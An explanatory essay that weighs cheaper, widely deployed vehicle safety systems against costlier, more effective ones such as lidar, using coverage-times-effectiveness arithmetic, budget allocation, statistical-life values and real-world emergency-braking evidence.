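# Cheaper and Widespread or Better and Rare: Comparing Vehicle Safety Systems When Cost Limits Deployment

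## The choice and the quantities it depends on

Vehicle safety systems, from automatic braking to driverless cars, differ in cost and in how many deaths they prevent, and high prices tend to keep the better ones out of many cars. A cheaper system that prevents fewer deaths per car can therefore prevent more deaths in total if enough extra cars have it. Whether it does depends on a few quantities that people often leave out of the argument. People who agree on all of them can still disagree about which system to build.

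The argument comes up often in online debates about self-driving cars. In one common version, a camera-only system costs the maker $3,000 a car and makes the car 50 times safer than a human driver, while a system with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, costs $10,000 and makes the car 100 times safer. The camera system saves more lives because more cars will have it. In a Hacker News thread under a comment by rappatic, the user iknowstuff went further, claiming that even cameras "only slightly better than humans" would save more lives than "a handful of lidar cars" if their low cost let them spread quickly.

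The 50 and the 100 are made up for illustration. For comparison, Miller's essay on self-driving car sensors, *Seeing Like a Sedan*, puts Waymo's robotaxis at roughly 11 times safer than human drivers, based on the company's reported crashes with serious injuries.

### What the example hides

A car that is 50 times safer has 98% fewer deaths, and one that is 100 times safer has 99% fewer. The camera system therefore prevents more deaths overall if its reach is at least about 1% greater than the lidar system's (a ratio of 99/98). If the cars that would get lidar account for 20% of road deaths, the cars that would get cameras have to account for a little over 20.2%. A price difference of $7,000 would almost certainly achieve that, so the example's assumptions determine its conclusion.

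Among cars equipped with either system, twice as many people would still die with cameras as with lidar. About 40,000 people a year die on US roads. If all those deaths involved vehicles that could carry either system, and every vehicle had the same one, 800 people a year would still die with cameras and 400 with lidar. The cheaper system has the advantage only while price limits the use of lidar.

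When the systems are less effective, a lower price alone no longer ensures that the cheaper one prevents more deaths. If the cheaper system prevents 30% of deaths and the more expensive one 60%, as with an invented System A at $500 a car and System B at $2,000, the cheaper one must be in twice as many cars to prevent as many deaths. If "slightly better than humans" means preventing 10% of deaths, against 90% for lidar, it must be in nine times as many. That may well happen if lidar is in only a handful of cars.

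Real safety systems mostly fall in this range. The 2024 rule on automatic brakes from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, cites estimates that such brakes cut front-to-rear crashes by 50% and crashes with pedestrians by 25% to 27%. Effects of this size leave room for a better system to prevent many more crashes.

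### Kinds of system and kinds of sensor

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) acts only when a crash is imminent. Its sensors track the vehicle or pedestrian ahead, and it brakes if the driver has not, or adds force if the driver has braked too gently. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* places emergency interventions at level 0 on the official 0-to-5 scale, because the human does all the driving.

Driver assistance, at levels 1 and 2, steers, controls speed, or does both for long stretches while the human watches the road and remains responsible. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", which the company now labels as supervised, is in this category despite its name. At level 3 the system drives, but a human must be ready to take over on request. Level 4 needs no human driver within a limited area, and level 5 needs none anywhere. According to NHTSA, no vehicle on sale in the United States is fully automated.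 Waymo's level 4 cars carry paying passengers in several cities, but they are not for sale.

The consequences of a mistake depend on the kind of system. If emergency braking misses a pedestrian, the driver may still brake, and if the driver doesn't, the result is roughly what it would have been without the system. If a driverless car misses the same pedestrian, nobody else is there to brake, and a human driver might have avoided the collision. Marc Pollefeys of ETH Zurich, quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*, says it is acceptable for a braking aid to miss the occasional pedestrian, while a system in complete control has a margin for error of fractions of a percent. Supervised assistance falls between the two, because the human is supposed to catch its errors but may have stopped paying attention.

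All these systems use some mix of cameras, radar and lidar. Cameras record light and colour, so they can read signs and traffic lights, but software has to estimate distance from their images. Radar uses radio waves to measure the distance and speed of objects. It works in heavy rain, fog and dust but gives less detail than lidar. Lidar builds a precise three-dimensional picture by day or night, but rain, snow and fog can block its laser pulses. Waymo uses all three, and its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) states that cameras "aren't enough". Tesla relies on cameras, and the evidence on that dispute needs a separate assessment.

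### The terms

A fleet's baseline deaths are the number of people, inside or outside its cars, who would die each year in crashes involving those cars if none had the system. In this example, that number is 100.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The share of baseline deaths that would involve vehicles with the system switched on | Cars with the system on would account for 50 of the 100 deaths, so coverage is 50% |
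| Prevented share | The fraction of baseline deaths, among covered vehicles, that the system prevents | It prevents 16 of those 50 deaths, or 32% |
| Caused share | Deaths the system itself brings about, as a fraction of the same baseline deaths | It brakes for an obstacle that isn't there and one person dies, which is 1 in 50, or 2% |
| Net effectiveness | Prevented share minus caused share | 32% minus 2% is 30%, or 15 lives |
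| Residual harm | All deaths that still occur with the system in place, both missed and caused | 34 missed deaths and 1 caused death make 35 |
| Cost limit | Whatever stops the better system from going on every vehicle | The maker can spare $500 a car and the better system costs $2,000 |

The fleet ends the year with 85 deaths: 50 involving cars without the system and 35 involving cars with it.

Coverage is the term people most often get wrong, because they infer it from sales figures. Old cars stay on the road for many years, so a feature fitted to every new car starts with low coverage. Some drivers also switch systems off. And some cars, drivers and times of day account for far more deaths than others, so a system on a tenth of all cars could cover much more or much less than a tenth of the deaths.

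The deaths a system causes are easy to leave out for a different reason, which is that a "times safer" figure already subtracts them from the deaths prevented. A system that prevents 32 deaths in 100 and causes 2 has the same net effectiveness as one that prevents 30 and causes none. The totals are the same for both, though the difference would probably matter to the families of the 2 people killed.

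### Why accuracy is not yet a number of lives

Engineers usually compare sensing systems by accuracy, meaning how well the software detects and locates the objects around the car. The standard scores reward real detections and penalise missed objects and false detections, but they mostly don't reflect whether an error could hurt anyone. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann et al., 2026) gives the example of a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane and a car 10 metres straight ahead on a collision course. Missing either one lowers the standard score by the same amount.

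One proposal is to measure each error by what it would demand of the car. For a missed object, this is how hard the car would have to brake to avoid it, and for a phantom object, how much speed the car would lose unnecessarily. On two public collections of recorded driving, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the proposal's danger thresholds. In principle, then, a developer could fix most of a system's errors without saving anyone. In one recording, the software tracked a phantom some 20 metres ahead for 19 seconds, long enough to call for about 26 km/h of needless slowing. On a busy road, slowing like this could cause a death if the driver behind doesn't expect it.

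Accuracy tracks safety fairly well, but not closely enough to rank two good systems. In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report how strongly several scores correlate with collision rates in simulated driving, where 1 would be a perfect match. Two standard scores reach 0.70 and 0.81. A score that also checks whether the software has placed an obstacle too far away, or made it too small, reaches 0.93. They then retrained a driving model to give more weight to errors on the near side of an obstacle. Its collision rate fell by about 30%, but its standard detection score also fell slightly, from 52.4% to 51.5%, so choosing by that score would have favored the model that crashed more.

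Other researchers have built the danger into the score. In *EPSM*, Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025) weight each missed object by how likely a collision is and how badly it would injure someone, and they count the worst error 16 times as heavily as an ordinary one. This is better, but it still produces a score rather than a death count. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025), which proposes a similar measure, warns that a good result does not guarantee a safe system, because the measure covers only what the car perceives. Estimating lives saved also requires knowing how often each dangerous situation arises, whether the car reacts in time, how fast it is still going on impact, and whether the human would have braked anyway.

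About 90% of new light vehicles built in 2022 had automatic emergency braking because of a voluntary commitment by carmakers. But the commitment covered low speeds, and NHTSA notes that the vast majority of deaths happen above 25 mph. A system could therefore pass every test in the commitment and have little effect on deaths.

### Who has to choose

When a carmaker adds a part, it has to accept less profit or raise the price of the car. Adding $1,000 of sensors to each of a million cars costs a billion dollars. Miller estimates that in 2019 Tesla's camera approach added perhaps $2,000 to the cost of a car, while a Waymo vehicle may have carried more than $100,000 of sensors and computers. Lidar has become much cheaper since then, so how much cost limits deployment depends heavily on the year.

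Most of the benefit of better pedestrian detection goes to people on foot rather than to the buyer who pays for it. NHTSA could not say whether buyers and makers would adopt pedestrian braking as quickly as braking that protects the people in the car. Demand can stall even for features that benefit occupants. Only about 70% of vehicles had electronic stability control and rear-view systems while the government's safety ratings recommended them.

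Regulators can overcome buyers' reluctance by mandating a system on every new car, but US law requires standards to be "practicable", which restricts how much performance NHTSA can demand and how soon. In November 2026 the agency proposed moving the deadline for its stricter braking standard from September 2029 to September 2031. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, current systems still have trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light, and the agency wants evidence on the risks of unexpected braking. The limit here is partly money and partly engineering time. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the proposal an "unnecessary delay", as quoted in Perez (2026), *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*.

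A robotaxi operator pays for the hardware itself and earns the money back over many trips, so it can afford sensors that few families would pay for. Cost still limits its growth, because every new car ties up capital. Waymo (2026) describes a new generation of hardware with cheaper lidar and less than half as many cameras as the last, and a factory working up to tens of thousands of units a year. That would be a large number of robotaxis but a very small share of the vehicles on American roads.

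An operator also pays for its crashes more directly than a buyer does. In a 2018 comment on the blog post *Driving without a map is another example of being cheap*, gwern suggested that operators count each death as a running cost of about $10 million, to cover lawsuits, delay and lost reputation. At that figure, $7,000 of extra sensors per car pays for itself if it averts one death for about every 1,400 cars. So the same lidar unit can be too expensive for a carmaker but worth buying for a robotaxi company.

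### Two positions

Some people think we should choose the system that saves the most lives in total. A person who dies because their car had no automatic brakes has lost as much as a person who dies because a cheap camera missed a truck. There may be far more deaths of the first kind, but they get less attention because investigators don't write reports on systems that weren't there. On this view, someone who blocks the cheaper system on principle owes an explanation to the people it would have saved. The view depends on two factual claims: that the cheaper system would spread much further, and that it would prevent more deaths than it causes. If either claim is false, the case for the cheaper system fails, and defenders of the view should say so.

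Others hold that a maker or a state may not settle for the weaker system when a better one exists. On this view, a maker that knows how to prevent a death but leaves out the part to save money has wronged the person who dies, however many lives it saves overall. Pedestrians never agreed to this trade-off, and buyers can rarely judge it. The cheap system might also become the accepted standard and weaken the pressure to make the better one affordable. Miller similarly argues that being as safe as a human is a poor target when the technology can do better, and he treats the choice of standard as a political one. The difficulty is that insisting on lidar does little for someone who can't afford a car that has it, and there will usually be a still better system to insist on next.

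Much of the dispute is about how to treat the cost limit. People who count total lives tend to take it as given and ask what to do within it, while people who demand the best available system want to know who set it. A fixed public budget and a maker's wish for a higher profit margin could keep lidar off the same number of cars and lead to the same number of deaths. Many who demand the best system would excuse the weaker one if the limit came from a fixed budget, but very few would if it came from the maker's margin.

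## Writing the comparison as an inequality

People who disagree about who set the cost limit can still agree on how many lives each system would save under it. The calculation needs three quantities:

lives saved a year = baseline deaths × coverage × net effectiveness

In the fleet of a million cars with 100 baseline deaths a year, suppose the cars with System A switched on would account for 80 of those deaths. A's net effectiveness is 30%, so it saves 100 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 24 lives a year. If the cars with System B switched on would account for 30 of the deaths, B, at 60%, saves 100 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 18 lives a year.

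Both systems would go on the same fleet, so baseline deaths appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel. A saves more lives when

coverage of A × net effectiveness of A > coverage of B × net effectiveness of B

which rearranges to

coverage of A ÷ coverage of B > net effectiveness of B ÷ net effectiveness of A

The right-hand side is the break-even ratio. For A and B it is 60 ÷ 30, or 2. The coverage ratio is 80 ÷ 30, about 2.7, so A prevents more deaths. You can rank the systems this way without knowing how many people die on the roads, but you need that number to decide whether either system is worth its price.

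Coverage can't exceed 100%, which limits how much a low price can help. Once B covers more than half of baseline deaths, A saves fewer lives even if every car has it. In general, the cheaper system can't save as many lives once the better system's coverage exceeds the cheaper system's net effectiveness divided by the better system's. This threshold is 11% for a 10% system against a 90% one, and about 99% for the 98% and 99% systems in the online example.

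"Times safer" figures need to be converted to net effectiveness before they go into the inequality. A car that is n times safer has a net effectiveness of 1 − 1/n. A makes a car about 1.4 times safer and B makes it 2.5 times safer, but dividing B's figure by A's gives 1.75, which is not the break-even ratio. In the online example, the same division gives 2 instead of 1.01.

### What the formula takes for granted

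Safety researchers use almost this formula. *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (Kovaceva, Bálint and colleagues, 2019) evaluated prototype brakes that an EU project had developed to protect cyclists and pedestrians. The researchers simulated nearly 2,000 recorded German crashes, combined the results with track tests, and scaled them up to Europe. They estimated that one version of the braking software would save about 1,840 cyclists and pedestrians a year if every car had it and it was always on. If 20% of cars had the system and 82% of drivers left it on, it would be active in 16.4% of cars (0.20 × 0.82) and save about 300 lives a year.

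They also warn that this straight-line relationship may be an oversimplification. It holds only if each additional car with the system saves as many lives as the one before, and there are two main reasons that might not be true.

Cars differ in risk, so 20% of cars may not account for 20% of deaths. Suppose a quarter of the cars in the example have B. If those cars have average risk, B saves 15 lives a year. If their buyers are careful people who would account for only 15% of the deaths, it saves 9. If they are the most dangerous quarter of the fleet and would account for more than half the deaths, it saves more than 30, which is more than A would save if every car had it.

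The other is that two cars with the system can be in the same crash. Suppose the brakes on either car could prevent it. If A gives each car an independent 30% chance of doing so, two cars with A prevent 51% of such crashes (1 − 0.7 × 0.7), rather than the 60% you would get by adding the two chances. This overlap shrinks the benefit of wide coverage, but it doesn't move the break-even point, because B on a random half of the cars also prevents 51%. The ranking can change if the failures are correlated. For example, if low sun blinds the cameras on both cars, the second car's brakes add little, and B on half the fleet could prevent more crashes.

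Of the two, I expect unequal risk to matter more in practice, because people who buy the newest and best-equipped cars are not a random sample of drivers. The calculations below assume equal risk except where I note otherwise.

### Adding a fixed budget

Suppose a single buyer, such as a government, has a fixed budget of $500 million to equip the million cars. At $500 each, it can put A on all of them and save 30 lives a year. The same money would put B, at $2,000 each, on 250,000 cars and save 15 lives a year.

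While the money is too short for either system to reach every car, coverage is just the budget divided by the cost of equipping the fleet. The budget then cancels too, and the inequality becomes a comparison of prices:

price of B ÷ price of A > net effectiveness of B ÷ net effectiveness of A

B costs four times as much as A and is twice as effective, so A saves twice as many lives per dollar at every budget up to $500 million.

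Past that point every car has A, so spending another $500 million on it saves no additional lives. More spending still puts B on more cars. At $1 billion B is on half the fleet and saves 30 lives, the same as A. Above $1 billion B saves more lives than A, and at $2 billion it is on every car and saves 60.

A mix of the two systems is a better use of $1 billion than either one alone, though. Installing B on a third of the cars costs $667 million, and installing A on the other two thirds costs $333 million. This saves 20 lives in each group, or 40 in total, which is 10 more than either system saves alone.

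| Budget | Lives saved a year, A only | B only | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 million | 15 | 7.5 | 15 (A on half the cars) |
| $500 million | 30 | 15 | 30 (A on every car) |
| $1 billion | 30 | 30 | 40 (B on a third, A on the rest) |
| $1.5 billion | 30 | 45 | 50 (B on two thirds, A on the rest) |
| $2 billion | 30 | 60 | 60 (B on every car) |

### Buying the cheapest next life

The mix is better because the first 30 points of effectiveness on a car cost $500, the price of A, while the next 30 cost another $1,500, the difference between A and B. Someone who puts B on one car and nothing on another pays $1,500 for the second 30 points, when $500 would have bought 30 points on the other car.

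Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1973), in *Critical Ratios and Efficient Allocation*, give the general rule for an agency with a fixed budget. The agency ranks projects by the ratio of benefit to cost and funds them from the top until the money runs out, paying for part of the last one if necessary. In their example, the agency has 70 to spend on five projects. The best two, with ratios of 4 and 2.5, use up 50. The remaining 20 pays for two thirds of a project with a ratio of 2, and the other two get nothing. The ratio at the cut-off, here 2, is the critical ratio. It is also the benefit per extra unit of a slightly larger budget, which economists call the shadow price of the constraint.

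The rule requires projects that are independent and that an agency can fund in any fraction. A and B aren't independent, because a car carries one or the other. The rule still works if the agency counts "put A on a car" as one project and "upgrade a car from A to B" as another. A million dollars spent on A saves 0.06 lives a year, and a million spent on upgrades saves 0.02. So the agency puts A on every car first and spends the rest on upgrades. With $1 billion, it can upgrade a third of the cars.

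The cheaper system isn't always part of the best plan. If B cost $900, upgrading a car from A to B would cost $400 and add the same 30 points that A provides for $500. The best plan for $500 million would then be to put B on 56% of the cars and nothing on the others, which would save 33 lives, compared with 30 for A on every car. The best plan includes A only if B's price divided by A's is larger than B's net effectiveness divided by A's.

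Unequal risk also changes the order in which to buy the systems. Suppose 10% of the cars, perhaps taxis and cars often driven at night, account for 30% of the deaths. Upgrading those cars from A to B costs $150 million and saves 9 lives a year, or 0.06 lives per million dollars. Putting A on all the other cars costs $450 million and saves 21 lives a year, or 0.047 per million. So the high-risk cars should get the better system before the other cars get any system. I doubt many people would be comfortable with this policy, but it saves the most lives at any budget too small to do both.

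### Taking the budget away

Without a fixed budget, each purchase has to be worth its price. We assume a car lasts 15 years and count a life saved in year 15 the same as one saved in year 1.

| Purchase for the whole fleet | Cost | Lives saved over 15 years | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A instead of nothing | $500 million | 450 | $1.1 million |
| B instead of nothing | $2 billion | 900 | $2.2 million |
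| B instead of A | $1.5 billion | 450 | $3.3 million |

The choice between the two systems depends on the last row, the incremental cost per life saved. US agencies judge whether $3.3 million is a lot by comparing it with the value of a statistical life. Despite its misleading name, this value measures what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death, not the worth of a particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives this figure for analyses with 2025 as the base year. The figure was $9.1 million for 2012 and has risen with prices and real incomes.

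The upgrade passes by a wide margin. It lowers expected deaths per car over 15 years by 0.00045, which is worth about $6,400 at $14.2 million a life, and it costs $1,500. B would still be worth installing on every car if the price gap were four times as large. It would also be worth installing if it were much less effective, because at the current price gap it needs to be only about 7 percentage points more effective than A.

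Discounting future lives reduces the margin but doesn't eliminate it. The White House budget office rescinded its 2023 guidance on cost-benefit analysis in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The 2003 guidance uses annual discount rates of 3% and 7%. At 7%, the upgrade costs about $5.5 million per life saved.

Real braking systems can be cheaper still. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports NHTSA's estimate that its 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking would cost the industry $354 million a year, or about $23 a vehicle. NHTSA expects the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year, according to the AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Finalizes Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate*. By the agency's own forecasts, then, the rule would cost just under $1 million per life saved, even without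 counting the injuries prevented. Most new cars already had some kind of automatic braking, so I read the $23 as mainly the cost of improving it, which is closer to an incremental cost than to the cost of a whole system.

So if the Department of Transportation's value is the right yardstick, A is the better choice only when a cost limit stops someone from buying upgrades that are worth their price. Adding $1.5 billion to a $500 million budget would save another 450 lives over the life of the fleet, so anyone who defends A on these numbers has to argue that the extra money isn't available.

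Cost limits carmakers more than robotaxi operators. According to the 2018 post *Driving without a map is another example of being cheap*, a $5,000 lidar adds about 2 cents a mile to the cost of a taxi that drives 250,000 miles, but $5,000 of parts adds $10,000 or more to the sticker price of a car for sale and moves it into a different class. Coverage depends on how buyers respond to that price increase, which needs to be estimated separately.

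### Much cheaper and slightly worse

A serious objection to using $14.2 million as the yardstick is that it measures what people would pay to avoid a death, whereas a body with a fixed budget needs to know what else the money could do. If guard rails would save a life for $2 million, spending $3.3 million a life on upgrades saves fewer lives than spending the same money on guard rails. Health economists have thought about this for longer than car safety analysts, because health services run on fixed budgets, and some of them have asked when a service should deliberately choose a worse treatment.

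Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Much cheaper, almost as good*, call a cheaper but less effective treatment "decrementally cost-effective" if it saves at least $100,000 for each quality-adjusted life-year lost. A quality-adjusted life-year is a year of life in full health, with years in poor health counting for less. The reasoning is that $100,000 can buy more than one such year elsewhere in the health system. Among 2,128 cost-effectiveness ratios from 887 publications, they found 9 qualifying comparisons, covering 8 innovations. These included opening blocked heart arteries through a thin tube instead of with bypass surgery, and sterilising and reusing dialysis filters. Savings ranged from $122 to almost $12,000 per patient, and losses from about 8 hours of healthy life to about a week.

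We can apply the same test to the cars. Choosing A over B saves $1,500 and loses 0.00045 lives per car. I assume each road death means 40 healthy years lost, so the loss per car is 0.018 of a year, or about six and a half days, which is within the range of the medical examples. The saving is about $83,000 per healthy year lost, so A narrowly fails the test. It would fail by more if the $100,000 threshold had kept up with prices since 2009. On the same assumption, the Department of Transportation's value works out at $355,000 per healthy year, and A fails by a wide margin. The medical threshold therefore favors cheap systems much more than the one American regulators use for roads.

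Only 0.4% of the comparisons qualified, which could mean that good cheap substitutes are rare or that few researchers look for them. *New and Dis-Improved*, a paper on less effective and less expensive treatments, notes that clinical research has focused almost entirely on innovations that improve quality or leave it unchanged. In *Caveat emptor NICE*, Dowie, Kaltoft and colleagues (2015) blame the rules of NICE, the body that advises England's health service on which treatments to pay for. NICE requires a new treatment to be clinically effective before it considers cost, so they argue that companies have no reason to submit one that is cheaper and a bit worse. The requirement can't be absolute, because NICE recommended the drug vinorelbine as one option for advanced breast cancer in 2002. *Considering patient perspectives in economic evaluations of health interventions* recounts that the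 only British analysis at the time had found vinorelbine slightly inferior to the alternatives and markedly cheaper.

People also don't treat losses and gains alike. O'Brien, Gertsen and colleagues (2002), in *Is there a kink in consumers' threshold value for cost-effectiveness*, compared what people would pay for a benefit with what they would demand to give up the same benefit. In every study reviewed, people demanded more than they would pay. The amount demanded was 1.1 to 3.6 times the amount they would pay in four studies of safety, and 1.9 to 6.4 times in two studies of health care. If public decisions should follow these preferences, a health service needs two thresholds, a buying price for health and a higher selling price. On a graph of cost against effect, the threshold line then has a kink where gains turn into losses.

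Later evidence is more mixed. In *A systematic review of the willingness-to-accept and willingness-to-pay disparities*, Wang, Yan and Li (2025) collected 35 health studies and subgroups and found a median ratio of 1.61. In 29 of the 35, people demanded more to give up a benefit than they would pay to get it, and in the other 6 it was the reverse. The highest ratio, 29, comes from a survey in which fewer than 5% of people answered the question about giving up the benefit, so I would ignore it. The most relevant result for cars comes from a British survey of 167 people about non-fatal road injuries, where the ratio was between 6 and 7.

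With the median, a buying price of $14.2 million a life implies a selling price of about $23 million. Adding B to cars that have A is then worthwhile up to an extra cost of about $6,400 a car, while removing B from cars that already have it is worthwhile only above about $10,300. Between those figures, the cars should keep whichever system they have. The kink makes no difference at the actual difference of $1,500, because A fails the test even with a single threshold.

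Dowie and colleagues think a public system should have no kink. Their main argument is that current patients may have some claim to keep the treatment they are on, but people who fall ill in the future have never had it, so nobody is taking it away from them. Someone who doesn't yet know which disease they will get should want the money to go wherever it produces the most health. They point out that a treatment that gains two healthy years and displaces one is as good as a treatment that loses two and frees the money to gain three.

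In the budget example, $1 billion buys B for half the cars. Replacing B with A on 167,000 of them frees $250 million, enough to put A on the 500,000 cars that have nothing. The downgrade causes five more deaths a year, and the new purchases prevent fifteen. If a lost life counts as much as 1.6 saved ones, the swap still passes. At 3.6, the top of O'Brien and colleagues' range for safety, it fails, and ten more people die every year than if the swap had been made. I find it hard to defend a rule with that result, at least when nobody knows in advance who is in which group.

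The comparison depends on the $250 million buying A for the other cars. Critics of cheap treatments in health care have likewise objected that nothing guarantees the savings go to something better. Dowie and colleagues accept this but reply that a health service knows just as little about what it gives up when it buys something expensive. That reply is fair for a service with one budget, where money saved in one department tends to be spent on patients in another, but it is much weaker for a carmaker. If a company drops a $1,500 sensor, the money may go into a lower price, which puts the system on more cars, or it may go to shareholders, in which case people lose a safety benefit without anyone else gaining one.

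### Errors that recur

The most common error is to compare average costs. A costs $1.1 million per life saved and B costs $2.2 million, so A is twice as good a buy while some cars have neither system. Once every car has A, the relevant figure is the $3.3 million that upgrading to B costs per extra life saved. Comparing averages can also make an expensive system look better than it is. Suppose a System C adds a $2,000 part to B and raises net effectiveness from 60% to 61%. Its average cost is $4.4 million per life saved, well under $14.2 million, but the added part costs $133 million for each life it saves. The average is so much lower because B accounts for nearly all the lives that C saves.

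If $500 million spent on A saves 30 lives a year, ignoring saturation implies that $2 billion would save 120, in a fleet where only 100 people die each year. The argument that a cheap system "saves more lives per dollar" therefore applies only up to a certain level of spending, which should be specified.

Counting missed deaths twice is a harder mistake to notice. With A on every car, 30 people live and 70 still die. Those 70 would have died without A too, and the 30% effectiveness figure already accounts for them, so they aren't harm done by A, though critics of cheap systems sometimes weigh them against the 30 saved. Deaths that the system causes do count against it, but net effectiveness has already subtracted them. Comparing lives saved gives the same result as comparing deaths remaining. For $500 million, A saves 15 more lives than B and so leaves 15 fewer deaths, 70 against 85. Adding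 the two differences to get 30 counts the same 15 people twice.

A related mistake is to count only deaths involving cars that have a system. If $500 million is spent on either system, cars with A are involved in 70 deaths a year and cars with B in 10, so A appears to be seven times as deadly. This count omits the 75 deaths in the B scenario that involve cars with no system.

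## Estimating the deaths each system prevents and causes

For a real system, researchers have to measure net effectiveness, and the usual methods are better at counting crashes than deaths.

### Four ways to measure effectiveness

In a track test, engineers drive a car at a mannequin and record whether it stops. *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin* draws on 6,919 tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund. Track tests are good for comparing two systems because they use the real hardware and put every car through the same situation. But the pedestrian is a mannequin, the driver isn't distracted, and the tester chooses the speeds. IIHS's current test for braking behind other vehicles uses 31, 37 and 43 mph, according to Automotive Fleet. To estimate lives saved from a test score,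 researchers have to work out how often real crashes resemble the test.

Simulations replay real crashes with the system added. Kovaceva and colleagues did this with German crashes, estimating the chance that the system would avoid each one and the impact speed if it didn't. They then multiplied the number of crashes at each impact speed by the risk of death or serious injury at that speed. The estimate therefore includes the benefit of hitting someone more slowly. In *Pedestrians and bicyclists*, Avelar estimates that a struck pedestrian's risk of serious injury or death is 67% at 35 mph and 32% at 25 mph.

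Simulated sensors tend to work better than real ones, so Kovaceva and colleagues treated the simulated result as a first estimate and corrected it with track tests. This correction doesn't account for crashes that only the system would cause. The method replays only crashes that happened without the system, so those crashes can't be in the data and the caused share comes out as zero.

The third method compares the crash records of cars with and without the system. The two groups may drive different distances, so researchers often use "quasi-induced exposure", which takes the number of crashes of a type the system shouldn't affect as a stand-in for distance driven. For emergency braking, they count crashes in which another vehicle hits the car from behind.

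Suppose cars without the brakes run into the vehicle ahead 1,000 times and get hit from behind 1,000 times. Cars with the brakes get hit from behind 500 times, which suggests they drove about half as much. If the brakes had no effect, we would expect these cars to run into the vehicle ahead 500 times. If they did so 250 times, the brakes prevented half of those crashes.

Crash records show what happens with real drivers in real weather, but they take years to accumulate, and estimating a system's effect from them requires cars without the system for comparison. Cars without emergency braking, for example, are becoming rarer. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that nearly all new US vehicles up to 10,000 pounds now have it.

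Insurance claims are the fourth source. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organisation of IIHS, links each car's identification number to its equipment and its claims. This gives large samples quickly, but a claim records a payment, so researchers have to guess what kind of crash led to it. In HLDI's study of Subarus, cars with the pedestrian-detecting system had 35% fewer pedestrian injury claims. Avelar explains that the researchers had assumed an injury claim involved a pedestrian if there was no claim for vehicle damage.

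The cost of claims is also a misleading measure of harm. CollisionWeek's *IIHS-HLDI’s Moore Says Crash Avoidance Systems Lower Overall Losses* (2026) reports that cars with sensors have far fewer claims but more expensive ones. The effects of individual features are hard to separate because carmakers sell them in bundles. HLDI (2025) found larger reductions in claims for Mazdas with more features, but those cars were also newer and had better versions of the older features.

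### What emergency braking does on the road

The largest study of crash records is *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data and the nonprofit MITRE analyses it. Nine carmakers supplied equipment records for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023. MITRE matched these to police reports from 16 states and used the method above, adjusting for the driver, road, weather and vehicle.

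| Type of crash | Reduction with the system | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Running into the vehicle ahead, all crashes | 49.1% | 48.5% to 49.7% |
| The same, moderate injury or worse | 55.3% | 53.8% to 56.8% |
| The same, serious injury or death | 41.8% | 36.2% to 46.9% |
| Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, any injury | 8.5% | 3.6% to 13.2% |
| The same, serious injury or death | 10.0% | 1.5% to 17.8% |

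The table has no row for deaths alone. PARTS tried to estimate the effect on deaths, but there were too few fatal crashes and the model was unstable, so we have to use the "serious injury or death" rows instead. PARTS plans to use the national register of fatal crashes next, but that may also give only a rough answer. When NHTSA used the register to study systems that keep a car in its lane, it estimated a 24% reduction in fatal crashes where a single vehicle leaves the road, with an interval from 2% to 42%.

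PARTS recorded whether a car had emergency braking but not whether it was switched on, so its figures already include drivers who switch it off. *Methods to Estimate Advanced Driver Assistance System Penetration Rates* (Goodall, 2024) describes a survey of cars at 14 dealerships in which 93% of emergency braking systems were on. When the PARTS figures are used in the formula from the previous section, every equipped car should count as covered, because reducing coverage by the remaining 7% would subtract the drivers who switch the system off twice.

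PARTS also did not separate cars whose automatic brakes use only a camera from cars that add radar. It shows that newer systems prevent more crashes (51.6% for model years 2021 to 2023, against 45.5% for 2015 to 2017), but it can't show how much radar contributes, which matters when choosing between a cheap system and a better one.

The evidence on pedestrians is less consistent. Jessica Cicchino's study of nearly 1,500 crashes found 27% fewer pedestrian crashes among vehicles with pedestrian crash avoidance than among identical models without it (IIHS, *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes*, 2022). Earlier studies of GM and Toyota vehicles found reductions of 14% and 16%, neither statistically significant (IIHS, 2022). PARTS, using more than 17,000 crashes, found a reduction of 8.5%.

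Part of the gap may exist because PARTS counted cyclists and people on scooters, whom many early systems weren't designed to detect. Another part may come from its adjustment for newer cars having fewer crashes anyway. For a forecast, 10% looks like a safer starting point than 27%, although it is an average that includes some old and poor systems.

The average reduction also doesn't apply in all conditions. Cicchino found 32% fewer pedestrian crashes in daylight and 33% fewer in the dark on lit roads, but no difference on unlit roads at night, where the speed limit was 50 mph or more, or when the car was turning. About three quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night, and IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022) reports that more than a third happen on unlit roads after dark. If automatic braking prevents a third of the deaths elsewhere and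 none on unlit roads at night, it prevents at most about 21% of pedestrian deaths, and fewer once fast roads and turns are taken into account.

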